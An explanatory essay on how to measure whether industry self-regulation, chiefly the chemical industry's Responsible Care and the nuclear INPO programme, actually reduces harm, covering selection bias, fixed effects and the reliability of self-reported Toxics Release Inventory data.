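# How to measure whether industry self-regulation changes outcomes

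## What would it mean for self-regulation to change an outcome?

In industry self-regulation, firms act together, usually through a trade association, to set themselves rules that go beyond what the law requires. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written environmental codes for their members. Most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry.

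Supporters credit self-regulation with speed, flexibility and low cost, since the people who write the rules know the business. Critics regard it as little more than a sham that keeps real regulation away, a view that Gunningham (1994) sets out in *Policing Pollution*. Both camps are making claims about what happens to pollution, injuries and accidents, which researchers could in principle check. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now write their own safety rules too, so the difficulty of checking matters beyond the older industries. Much of what researchers know about this difficulty comes from two American programmes.

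### Responsible Care and INPO

Responsible Care is the safety and environmental programme of the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's main trade association, formerly called the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Canadian producers had started a programme of the same name in the mid-1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. They add that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one firm's accident damaged every firm's reputation. The association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

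The programme consists of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contain over 100 management practices. The codes prescribe practices and set no emission levels. For example, the pollution prevention code requires a firm to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the firm decides how much to reduce and how. Each year every member assesses its own progress, and its chief executive signs the result and sends it to the association. When King and Lenox wrote, no outsider had to verify any of this, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The rules are stricter today. Members must run a management system that third-party auditors certify, as Dow explains in *Responsible Care*. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more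 than 2,000 such audits since 2004.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, is more intrusive. US utilities created it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reasoned that meeting government regulations does not guarantee safety, and recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO sends teams, which include engineers from other utilities, into each member's plants about every two years. The teams compare what they see with INPO's standards, and INPO then gives the plant a written report and an overall numerical score.

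INPO has no legal authority. GAO, Congress's audit office, described it in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) as a catalyst for peer pressure that sets objectives and leaves the means to the utilities. According to INPO's own account in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, evaluation results affect what a utility pays for insurance. INPO can also take a complaint to a utility's board of directors and ultimately suspend the utility's membership. The evaluation reports are confidential.

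### Adoption, compliance, behaviour and harm

Saying that self-regulation "works" can mean at least four things, and a programme can succeed at one while failing at the next. Nash's account of the chemical distributors' association, which runs its own code, illustrates them. A distributor *adopts* the code when it joins the association. It *complies* when it does what the code requires, such as having a documented procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Its *behaviour* is how the crew unloads the trucks on an ordinary day. The *harm* is a spill or a burned worker. An auditor who checks management systems can confirm that the procedure exists but learn almost nothing about how the crew works. Because of this gap, a group of 18 chemical manufacturers paid for a separate inspection of how distributors handle the chemicals in practice.

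A firm can comply honestly with a rule without changing its behaviour, because the rule may require only a document or the firm may already have been doing what it requires. Nash recounts a 1995 study by Howard and colleagues of 16 mid-sized firms that had all adopted the same Responsible Care codes. Some did little more than write down their existing practices, while others, at the other extreme, put significant resources and senior managers' time into new ones.

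A company can also change its behaviour without reducing the harm. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the pollution prevention code with a programme to use less paper in its offices. It would then have adopted the code, followed it and changed its behaviour, but its toxic emissions would be the same.

"Outcome" here means the last of the four, the harm or benefit that a programme exists to change. Researchers often cannot observe it directly, so they use a proxy that is easier to count and that they expect to move with it. INPO executive Jeff Place, for example, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the institute aims to halve the number of "consequential events" at plants, which it treats as precursors to more serious ones. Fewer precursors should mean fewer accidents, but only as long as the two stay connected. An audit count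 is a less direct proxy because it measures only compliance.

### The missing number

Even when the right outcome has been measured well, it is not obvious what to compare it with. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) offers two comparisons. It reports that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017, and that members are three times "safer than the overall business of chemistry".

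Both figures could be accurate without showing that the programme reduced injuries. The first compares members with their own past, but injury rates can fall for many reasons, such as automation, new regulations or the closure of old plants, and some of the 26% fall might have happened without the programme. The second compares members with the whole industry, which presumably includes them, but members may be larger and richer companies that would have had fewer injuries anyway.

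A self-regulation programme changes an outcome if the outcome differs from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same firms over the same period without the programme. The *effect on members* is the difference between members' actual and counterfactual outcomes, averaged over the members. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcomes, because the members did take part.

The raw gap between members and non-members does contain the effect, mixed with something else. Write

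- A for members' average emissions with the programme,
- B for the average that the same members would have had without it,
- C for non-members' average emissions.

The raw gap is A − C. Subtracting B and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

or, in words,

raw gap = effect on members + selection bias.

The selection bias, B − C, is the difference that would have existed anyway. This decomposition is standard in causal inference, and Ding (2023) gives it in more general notation in *A First Course in Causal Inference*. He also notes that the bias can be arbitrarily large unless participation is assigned at random.

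Selection bias can make a programme that works look harmful. In an invented example, members of a programme emit 80 units of pollution each, on average, and non-members emit 60. Without the programme, the members would have emitted 90. The raw gap is 80 − 60 = +20, so members pollute a third more than non-members. But the programme's effect on members is 80 − 90 = −10, a cut of about 11%. The selection bias is 90 − 60 = +30, because the firms that joined would have polluted more than non-members even without the programme.

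It would be natural to hope that the raw gap at least limits what the effect could be. It doesn't. The 80 and the 60 are in the data, but the 90 is not, and other values fit the same data equally well:

| Members' emissions without the programme | Effect on members | Selection bias | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | +30 | +20 |
| 80 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| 70 | +10 | +10 | +20 |

The table shows the same +20 for a useful programme, one with no effect and a harmful one. Studying more firms or measuring outcomes more precisely will not distinguish these rows. That requires an argument about the first column, and most study designs used in research on self-regulation are attempts to supply one.

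The effect on members is an average, so even a correct figure of −10 could mean that every member cut 10 units, or that half of them cut 20 and the rest did nothing. A government deciding whether to make membership compulsory needs to know the effect the programme would have on firms outside it, which could be quite different if those firms had less to improve.

The arithmetic also assumes that the programme does not affect non-members. Responsible Care may have affected them. Its codes call on members to audit their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary, and Nash traces the distributors' own code to this pressure. Suppose that in the example the non-members would have emitted 65 units without the programme, and emit 60 because some of its practices reached them. The effect on members is still −10. The difference that would have existed without the programme is now 90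 − 65 = +25, and the remaining +5 of the gap comes from the programme's reduction of non-members' emissions. A study that assumes non-members are unaffected would count that reduction against the programme.

### Panel data and uncertainty

Researchers do better with panel data, which follow the same firms or plants over several years. King and Lenox assembled a panel of 3,606 chemical facilities for 1987 to 1996, starting before Responsible Care began. A panel lets researchers compare each plant with its own past, whereas one year of data only lets them compare members with non-members. Comparing a plant with its own past removes any lasting difference between plants, such as an old design, but not differences that change over time. If members were already cleaning up faster before they joined, a researcher who made only this simple comparison would mistake the trend for an effect of the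 programme.

Any estimate is also uncertain because of chance, and researchers usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. Suppose the estimated effect on members is −10 units, with a 95% confidence interval from −25 to +5. If the study's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Roughly, the data are compatible with anything from a large cut to a small increase. Because the interval includes zero, researchers call the result "not statistically significant" at the 5% level, which means that if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero more than 5% of the time.

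That does not show that the programme did nothing, because the interval also includes a cut of 25 units. A statistically significant effect can also be too small to matter. For most purposes, an effect of −0.5 with an interval from −0.9 to −0.1 is trivial, even though it is significant. These mistakes are so common that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to them, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers make fewer errors with confidence intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate the certainty that a particular interval contains the true value.

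A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for selection bias. With data on ten thousand firms, the interval around the raw gap in the invented example might be as narrow as +19 to +21, even though the true effect is negative.

### Four obstacles

The +30 in the example comes from self-selection. Firms decide whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect the outcome. King and Lenox expected large, well-known companies to join Responsible Care because they had the most reputation to lose, and heavy polluters to join because membership offered some protection. Either motive would make members differ from non-members before the programme had any effect.

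Nuclear power in the US has no comparison group. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no equivalent of the example's 60. New companies may eventually provide a comparison group. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. TerraPower has since become the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). But a startup with a novel small reactor differs from an established utility in so many ways that comparing them would reintroduce self-selection.

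Firms can be slow to put a programme into practice, so its launch date is a poor guide to when it could have begun to work. The chemical association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 with no deadline for implementation. Nash reports that the board did not set one until 1996, when it chose 31 December 1999. An evaluation of the early 1990s would have included many firms that had adopted the codes but were still some way from following them.

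The fourth obstacle is self-reported data, which affects even the numbers that seem secure, the 80 and the 60. King and Lenox took their emissions figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that American plants fill in themselves. The American Chemistry Council's injury statistics come from its members, and INPO works largely from data that utilities send it. Firms may deliberately under-report, but honest reporting can also mislead. If joining a programme leads a firm to look more carefully for leaks, the firm can report a rise in emissions in a year when they fell.

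## Can data reported by the regulated firms be trusted?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later study of Responsible Care, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, relied on the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), as King and Lenox had. They had little choice. Experts interviewed by ProPublica called the TRI "the only game in town" and "the best available data". It covers more than 21,000 industrial sites, but most of its numbers are the plants' own estimates.

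### How a plant arrives at its number

Congress created the register in 1986. A plant in a covered industry must report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and exceeds a yearly threshold for a listed chemical. The threshold is 25,000 pounds for manufacturing or processing the chemical and 10,000 pounds for using it in some other way. Some especially persistent chemicals have much lower thresholds.

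These thresholds are based on how much of a chemical a plant handles, which can be very different from how much escapes. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to file a report, while a plant that uses 100,000 pounds and loses 1,000 does.

Plants that report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a register run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), state how many pounds of a chemical they released and how many they treated, recycled, burned for energy or sent elsewhere (EPA, *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data*, 2025). The law does not require plants to measure these quantities. They use measurements they already have for other reasons, and otherwise make "reasonable estimates" (EPA, *TRI Data Quality Process*).

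Plants commonly estimate their emissions by multiplying their activity by an emission factor, the typical quantity released per unit of activity. Suppose the factor for a painting process is 0.02 pounds of solvent per gallon of paint. A plant that uses 50,000 gallons reports 1,000 pounds. If its workers start closing the lids and the true loss halves, the plant still reports 1,000 pounds until somebody changes the factor. Research that relies on these reports can therefore miss the careful everyday work that a safety code is supposed to produce. A plant can also report a cut without reducing its emissions, by adopting a lower factor. ProPublica notes that EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that emission factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries.

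Some errors make a plant look worse than it is. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. One form of chromium, hexavalent chromium, is a potent carcinogen, so ProPublica's reporters investigated what looked like an environmental disaster. They found that in 2016 the company had mistakenly begun to count all the chromate materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the aeroplanes or ended up in its pollution controls.

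The reporters then tried to contact the 200 plants that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk to their neighbours. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29% said they had made errors. This rate can't be applied to the whole register, because the reporters had picked plants with alarming numbers, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be overstatements. The reporters also acknowledge that companies correct over-reporting much more readily than under-reporting.

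EPA checks the data. Its reporting software, compulsory since 2013, flags likely mistakes as plants fill in the form. After the July deadline, staff contact plants with the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. The following spring, they look into unusual reports, such as identical quantities two years in a row, or almost no air releases of a volatile chemical that the plant keeps in bulk. They also contact plants that have stopped reporting.

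Checks like these find numbers that look strange, but they are much less likely to find a plant that leaves out a third of its emissions every year, since nothing in its figures stands out. Even a strange number can stay in the data if the plant says it is correct. When EPA staff asked about Boeing's chromium, the factory said the data were accurate, and nothing more happened until reporters called.

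The threat of punishment probably does little to make the reports accurate. Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, cite a finding that fewer than 2% of EPA's environmental compliance cases in one year concerned TRI reports. TRI cases usually involve plants that filed nothing, rather than plants that filed wrong numbers.

Plants may revise old reports at any time, so the published data can also change after the event. According to ProPublica, an investigation by The Intercept found that several plants edited their reports on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, after EPA judged it 30 times more carcinogenic than previously thought. Researchers who download the data a year apart may therefore get different numbers. EPA's inspector general also warned that the public would not always get accurate or consistent figures on releases from public sewage works,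 according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

### Plants and chemicals that come and go

The thresholds can cause another kind of error even if every plant reports honestly. Suppose a plant releases 40% of the solvent it uses. One year it uses 10,500 pounds and reports a release of 4,200. The next year it uses 9,500 pounds and releases 3,800, but reports nothing because its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold. Its releases fell by 400 pounds, but anyone who treats the missing entry as zero will calculate a fall of 4,200.

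Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this problem with data from Massachusetts, where plants must by law report how much of each chemical they use as well as release, and can explain on the form why they have stopped reporting a chemical. She found that up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report. Rankings that sort plants into quarters, from cleanest to dirtiest, may be wrong up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits and come from one state, but they are large enough to hide the effect of most voluntary programmes.

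Researchers still have to decide how to treat missing entries. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026), a study of parent companies and toxic releases from 1992 to 2023, enters zero when a plant that reports in some years is absent in another. It argues that the omitted releases are probably small, but adds that its zeros are not "a verified absence of all physical emissions". Entering zeros may be reasonable for national totals, but it is riskier when comparing members with non-members. If a programme leads members to use less of a chemical, more of them will fall below the reporting threshold, and the zeros will make the programme look more effective than it is. Leaving out the missing years is no better, since it discards the plants that really did eliminate a chemical. A more cautious approach is to run the analysis twice, once with zeros and once with the most that each absent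 plant could have released without having to report. If the two results disagree, the data are not enough to show whether the programme reduced releases.

The reported total also rises when chemicals or industries are added to the program, even if no plant releases more. EPA's *Making Year-to-Year Comparisons of TRI Data* describes a large expansion of the chemical list that took effect in 1995 and the addition of seven industries in 1998. The recent additions to the list are mostly PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. According to EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*, the number of PFAS on the list rose from 196 to 205 for the 2025 reporting year. EPA (2026) added one more in February, and plants will first report it in July 2027.

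Changes to reporting forms can make emissions appear to fall when they haven't. GAO explains that a December 2006 rule let more plants file a short form instead of the detailed one. The short form gives no quantities, so a plant that switched to it could disappear from the totals while its emissions stayed the same. Congress reversed the rule in 2009.

In a small enough category, one plant can dominate the trend. EPA's *Lead Air Releases Trend in the 2015 TRI National Analysis* reports that releases of lead to the air fell by 40% between 2005 and 2015 but rose by 35% in 2015. The whole increase came from a metal-stamping plant that had never reported before, so the results of a study ending in 2015 would have reflected that plant as much as the industry.

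### What pounds leave out

A pound of one chemical can be thousands of times more dangerous than a pound of another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore multiplied each release by a toxicity weight from an EPA model, the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators, and added up the results. For example, if a plant releases one chemical with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 500, a pound of the second adds as much to the plant's total as 500 pounds of the first.

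| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild chemical (pounds) | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Nasty chemical (pounds) | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Total pounds | 1,010 | 515 | −49% |
| Toxicity-weighted total | 6,000 | 8,000 | +33% |

The plant has halved its pounds and become more dangerous. A study that counts only pounds would record a success.

But weighting also magnifies errors in the figures for the most toxic chemicals. The TRI form does not let a plant report hexavalent chromium separately from the much safer trivalent kind, so EPA assumes what share is hexavalent. For Boeing's factory, it assumed about a fifth of an inflated chromium total, which came to more than 1,100 pounds of a potent carcinogen. Toxicity weights also leave out how many people live downwind and how much they breathe, both of which affect harm. EPA used to publish estimates of cancer risk with its national air pollution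 data, but it left them out of the latest update while still releasing the raw figures, as Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*. Researchers who want such estimates now have to calculate their own.

The register also doesn't directly record how much a plant produces. A factory that makes 20% less paint will usually emit less, with or without a code of conduct, so researchers would like to know the pollution per unit of output, called pollution intensity.

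The TRI form asks for a "production ratio", this year's output divided by last year's. A plant whose output fell by 20% should enter 0.8, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that it may enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They base this on their analysis of the data and on conversations with other researchers and EPA staff. They also mention an oil industry survey in which companies had no well-established method for calculating the ratio. Suppose this plant's emissions fell from 100 to 80, in line with output. Dividing 80 by 0.8 gives 100, so emissions per unit of output have not changed. Dividing by 8 gives 10, an apparent improvement of 90%, and dividing by 80 gives 1, an apparent improvement of 99%. A researcher who multiplies the yearly ratios together to track output over a decade carries the mistake into every later year.

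King and Lenox used the production ratio, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think it may be one reason why some of King and Lenox's estimates were inconclusive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead divided emissions by the number of employees, using figures from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. This measure is also imperfect, because a plant that replaces half its workers with machines doubles its emissions per employee even if its total emissions stay the same. So they repeated the analysis with total emissions, and again with emissions divided by the square of the number of employees, to see whether the conclusion depended on the denominator.

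### Comparing the reports with the air

One way to test self-reported data is to compare them with measurements the plants do not control. Reported TRI air emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s, and De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) tested whether the air had improved to match. As Long and colleagues describe the study, it compared readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations with the reports of plants within 50 kilometres, for 12 pollutants. When plants reported large falls, the monitors did not always show similar ones. The discrepancies were most serious for lead and nitric acid.

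This is good reason to doubt that the air improved as much as the reports suggest, but it doesn't prove that plants under-reported. A monitor measures the concentration of a chemical in the air, whatever its source. Cars, small workshops and plants below the reporting threshold all contribute, and a 50-kilometre radius contains many of them. If their emissions grew while the large plants cleaned up, the monitors would show little improvement even if the reports were accurate.

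Some of the reported improvement did happen, though perhaps not by as much as reported. EPA's *National Air Quality and Emissions Trends Report, 1999* found falling concentrations of most of the toxic pollutants monitored, most consistently benzene and lead. The fall in benzene is weak evidence about factories, because most benzene comes from vehicles. The fall in lead is compatible with de Marchi and Hamilton's finding, because lead in the air can fall even while plants overstate how much they have cut emissions.

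### The first-digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton also ran a test that needs no monitor next to the plant. It relies on Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large collections of numbers. One might expect each digit from 1 to 9 to come first equally often, about 11% of the time. Instead, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives these expected frequencies:

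| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

A quantity growing at a steady percentage rate spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9, because it has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. Data that range over several powers of ten, as emissions do, often show the same pattern, which people who make up numbers tend not to reproduce.

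In data that follow Benford's law, 1 is the most common first digit, 2 is the next most common, and so on to 9. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if the monitor readings for a chemical follow this pattern, the plants' reports on that chemical should too. The reports on lead and nitric acid did not, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

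Two later studies are more reassuring, though neither refutes this. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports before and after a 2001 EPA rule that tightened the requirements for lead. Accuracy improved significantly after the rule, which puzzled them because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule led firms to invest in better record-keeping, and that growing public concern about lead also contributed. An improvement after 2001 is consistent with poor reports in the 1990s, the period that worried de Marchi and Hamilton.

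The other study, *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), examined total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flood disasters. The first digits of these totals fitted the law closely, with observed shares differing from the expected ones by about a third of a percentage point on average. The study concludes that the data show no sign of widespread error or manipulation. That is more than the test can support, because it pooled all chemicals. The irregularities found earlier were in two chemicals out of 12, and irregularities in so few chemicals can easily disappear in a total.

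The second reason, which applies to every first-digit test, is that these tests can't detect underreporting when all plants underreport by the same fraction. Suppose the true emissions follow Benford's law and every plant reports exactly half of what it emits. Numbers that began with a 2 or a 3 now begin with a 1. Those numbers made up 17.6% and 12.5% of the data, so the new share of 1s is 30.1%, which is what Benford's law predicts. The same holds for the other digits and for any other constant fraction.

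A plant could also subtract 10% from last year's figure and report the result, and the first digits would not reveal the change. In a programme that promises "ongoing reduction", this is probably the most tempting kind of misreporting. Failing the test doesn't prove misreporting either, because honest plants that round their estimates to 500 or 5,000, or that all use the same emission factor, can produce too many of some digits. The test takes little effort and is useful for finding groups of reports that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show who misreported, in which direction, or why.

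### When the error depends on membership

Inaccurate data do not always ruin a comparison. If each group's average report equals its average emissions plus an average error, then

reported gap = true gap + (members' average error − non-members' average error).

Reporting errors unrelated to membership tend to cancel out. They make the estimate less precise, but a larger sample makes up for that. A bias shared by all firms also has a limited effect on the comparison. If members and non-members both report 70% of their emissions, the percentage difference between them is still correct.

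Reported data can mislead when membership changes how a plant reports. For example, a hypothetical plant joins a programme and cuts its true emissions from 100 to 90. The programme also leads the plant to search harder for leaks, so the share of its emissions that it finds and reports rises from 70% to 90%. Its reported emissions therefore rise from 70 to 81, even though its true emissions fell.

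| | Before joining | After joining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emissions | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Reporting coverage | 70% | 90% | |
| Reported emissions | 70 | 81 | +16% |

The plant's reported emissions rose even though its actual emissions fell. Comparing it with non-members does not correct the error. If they emit 100 units and report 70 in both years, the plant appears to have done 16% worse than they did, when it actually did 10% better. Even a smaller rise in coverage, to about 78% of emissions, would hide the improvement, because the plant would still report 70 units. Similarly, an AI developer that starts searching its logs for misuse could see its incident count rise because it is finding more misuse.

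The error can also make a programme look more effective than it is, since a company that has promised to reduce emissions may prefer the lowest estimate it can defend. If the share of its emissions that the plant reported fell from 90% to 70% while its true emissions rose from 90 to 100, its reported emissions would fall from 81 to 70.

Long and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Konar and Cohen in which companies' reported emissions fell along with their share prices. The companies may have understated their emissions, but a company in trouble may also produce less, or clean up to win back investors. The TRI alone is not enough to separate these explanations, because it contains nothing from which to calculate coverage. A study that relies on it has to assume that coverage changed equally among members and non-members. That assumption may not hold, because Zahran and colleagues' result suggests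 that the accuracy of reports can change when the rules do. Unlike the lead rule, a voluntary code applies only to members, so any improvement it brings in record-keeping would show up as a difference between the two groups.

### Records that are harder to shade

A firm has less control over records that somebody else makes. A sprained wrist may appear only in the company's own injury log, and a supervisor can decide that it does not count. But a doctor records an injury treated in hospital, and a death has a death certificate. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) uses a measure of more severe harm, and reports that chemical releases from accidents that hurt or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years.

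Such records capture only part of the harm. Deaths are rare, so a small programme may go years without one whether or not it works. A rising count might also reflect more plants or more production, and an industry-wide total does not separate members from non-members. Deaths and hospital admissions are a far better measure of harm from explosions than from slow pollution, where a cancer may appear decades later and have several possible causes. A death is difficult to hide, but its cause can be disputed. Long and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the count depended on whether doctors had the right tests and whether they attributed a death to the virus or to an underlying illness.

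So researchers cannot abandon the TRI for hospital records, but they can make it more trustworthy, starting with a fixed list of chemicals. EPA's long-term comparisons leave out chemicals that joined or left the list during the period, and some whose reporting rules changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger likewise kept only chemicals with consistent reporting requirements since 1988. This removes false increases, but it also hides any switch to a newer chemical. A series that starts in 1988 cannot include PFAS, so a plant that replaced an old solvent with a PFAS would look as if it had stopped polluting.

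Outside monitors can detect pollution that plants fail to report. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, measured ethylene oxide at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. EPA's upper limit of acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. At the site with the highest reading, two other research groups got similar results from three continuous analysers, each using a different technique, so a faulty instrument is unlikely to explain the reading.

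These readings are a much closer measure of harm than a plant's own estimate, but five days of them in one month cannot be compared directly with an annual total in pounds. To evaluate a programme, researchers would need years of readings from before and after plants joined, near both members and non-members. They would also need wind data to work out which plant the gas came from.

Comparing a firm's entries in two registers is a cheaper check. Boeing's Portland factory told Oregon's environmental regulator that it had released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, while EPA's records for the following year implied 1,166.76 pounds. The discrepancy helped ProPublica's reporters find the error, and they could trust Oregon's figure because the state requires companies to submit their calculations and checks them. Without such checks, agreement between two registers is weak evidence, because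 a plant can send the same bad estimate to both. It also matters who chooses and pays the checker. In a randomised trial in India, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

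## Do members differ because of the programme, or did different firms join?

Even with accurate emissions data, self-selection would still be a problem. Some firms join a programme because they are dirty. King and Lenox expected the protection that membership offers to attract these firms. When every member can point to the same code, outsiders find it harder to identify the dirty ones, and a firm facing a lawsuit can argue that it followed accepted practice. Dirty firms also have the most to learn from the workshops and advice that come with membership.

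Other firms join because they are already clean or expect to be soon. A company that has already decided to replace an old production line can join, let its emissions fall as planned, and advertise the reduction as a sign of its commitment.

A useful programme can look harmful if heavy polluters join it, and a useless one can look effective if it attracts firms that were already about to improve. The direction of the bias also depends on the measure. A heavily polluting plant looks bad when emissions are compared, but it may look good when improvement is compared, because it has not yet made the cheap changes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger conclude that nobody can know the direction of the bias in advance.

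### How King and Lenox compared members with non-members

The 3,606 plants in King and Lenox's panel belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A big plant usually emits more than a small one, and a maker of synthetic fibres more than a maker of industrial gases, so King and Lenox needed a measure that allowed for both. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, taking the weights from the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency response under federal rules (one pound for arsenic, 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol). Then, for each narrow sector of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

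expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

Size here comes from the number of employees, and a, b and c are the numbers that best fit the plants in that sector and year. A plant's score is

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

which they rescaled so that sectors with very different emissions could be compared. A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its size and sector would predict. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

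King and Lenox then examined which companies had joined, using a probit regression, which estimates how the probability of membership changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. Companies that were members in 1990 were larger than other companies, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names, based on which companies business students recognised. Members also operated in dirtier sectors and were dirtier than was typical for their sector. King and Lenox estimated that a company with a 9% chance of being a member would have had a chance of about 13% if its relative emissions had been one point higher.

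Members may not have been as dirty as they appeared. King and Lenox point out that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Members may also have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make their plants look small and their emissions look excessive for their size.

The main test concerned improvement, meaning the fall in a company's score from one year to the next. For 1990 to 1996 they estimated

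improvement = d × membership + effects of recorded characteristics + everything else,

where membership is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The number d is then the difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members with the same relative emissions, sector emissions, size, focus on chemicals and fame. It came out at −0.045 for companies and −0.021 for plants, both statistically significant. Members were improving more slowly than similar non-members.

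The difference was small, roughly a ninth of the 0.4 or so by which a company's score typically moved from one year to the next. The score also compares plants with others in the same sector and year, so it would not show any benefit that Responsible Care had brought equally to every plant in a sector, members and non-members alike.

More importantly, the equation adjusts only for characteristics the researchers recorded. Suppose members tended to own older reactors, which are hard to clean up. These firms would have improved slowly anyway, so d would be negative even if Responsible Care had no effect.

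### What fixed effects remove

Comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences between companies. In a regression, researchers do this by giving each company its own constant, called a fixed effect. The estimate then depends on how a company's outcomes differ between years when it was a member and years when it was not.

Here are three invented companies, with their yearly improvement:

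| Company | Before 1993 | From 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, always a member | 2% | 2% |
| Birch, never a member | 5% | 5% |
| Cedar, joined in 1993 | 3% | 4% |

From 1993, the two members improve by 3% a year on average and the non-member by 5%, so membership looks harmful. With fixed effects, the estimate comes from Cedar, whose annual rate of improvement rises by one percentage point when it joins, while the other firms' rates stay the same. Alder may have gained or lost a great deal from membership, but it has no non-member years for comparison, so it contributes nothing to the estimate.

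Most members of Responsible Care were like Alder. King and Lenox's main analysis starts in 1990, by which time the 130 founding companies had already joined, so the fixed-effects estimate depends on the few companies that joined or left afterwards. The 95% confidence intervals below follow from their published standard errors:

| | Effect on yearly improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
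| Companies, without fixed effects | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Companies, with fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
| Plants, without fixed effects | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

With fixed effects, neither estimate is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the harmful effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for self-selection. The estimate for companies moved further from zero and lost its significance because its interval became almost three times as wide, as one would expect when so few companies supply the information. The estimate for plants shrank, but its new interval still contains the whole of the old one.

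Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore regard the result as weak evidence that the programme had no effect. The unreliable production ratio weakens the evidence further, because fixed effects remove the real, lasting differences between plants and leave the year-to-year noise.

The intervals are evidence against a large benefit, at least among the companies that switched. Similarly, King and Lenox are cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that the programme did not speed it up. However, this conclusion applies mainly to late joiners, which had at most a few years to put the codes into practice before the data ended in 1996. The founders may have responded differently.

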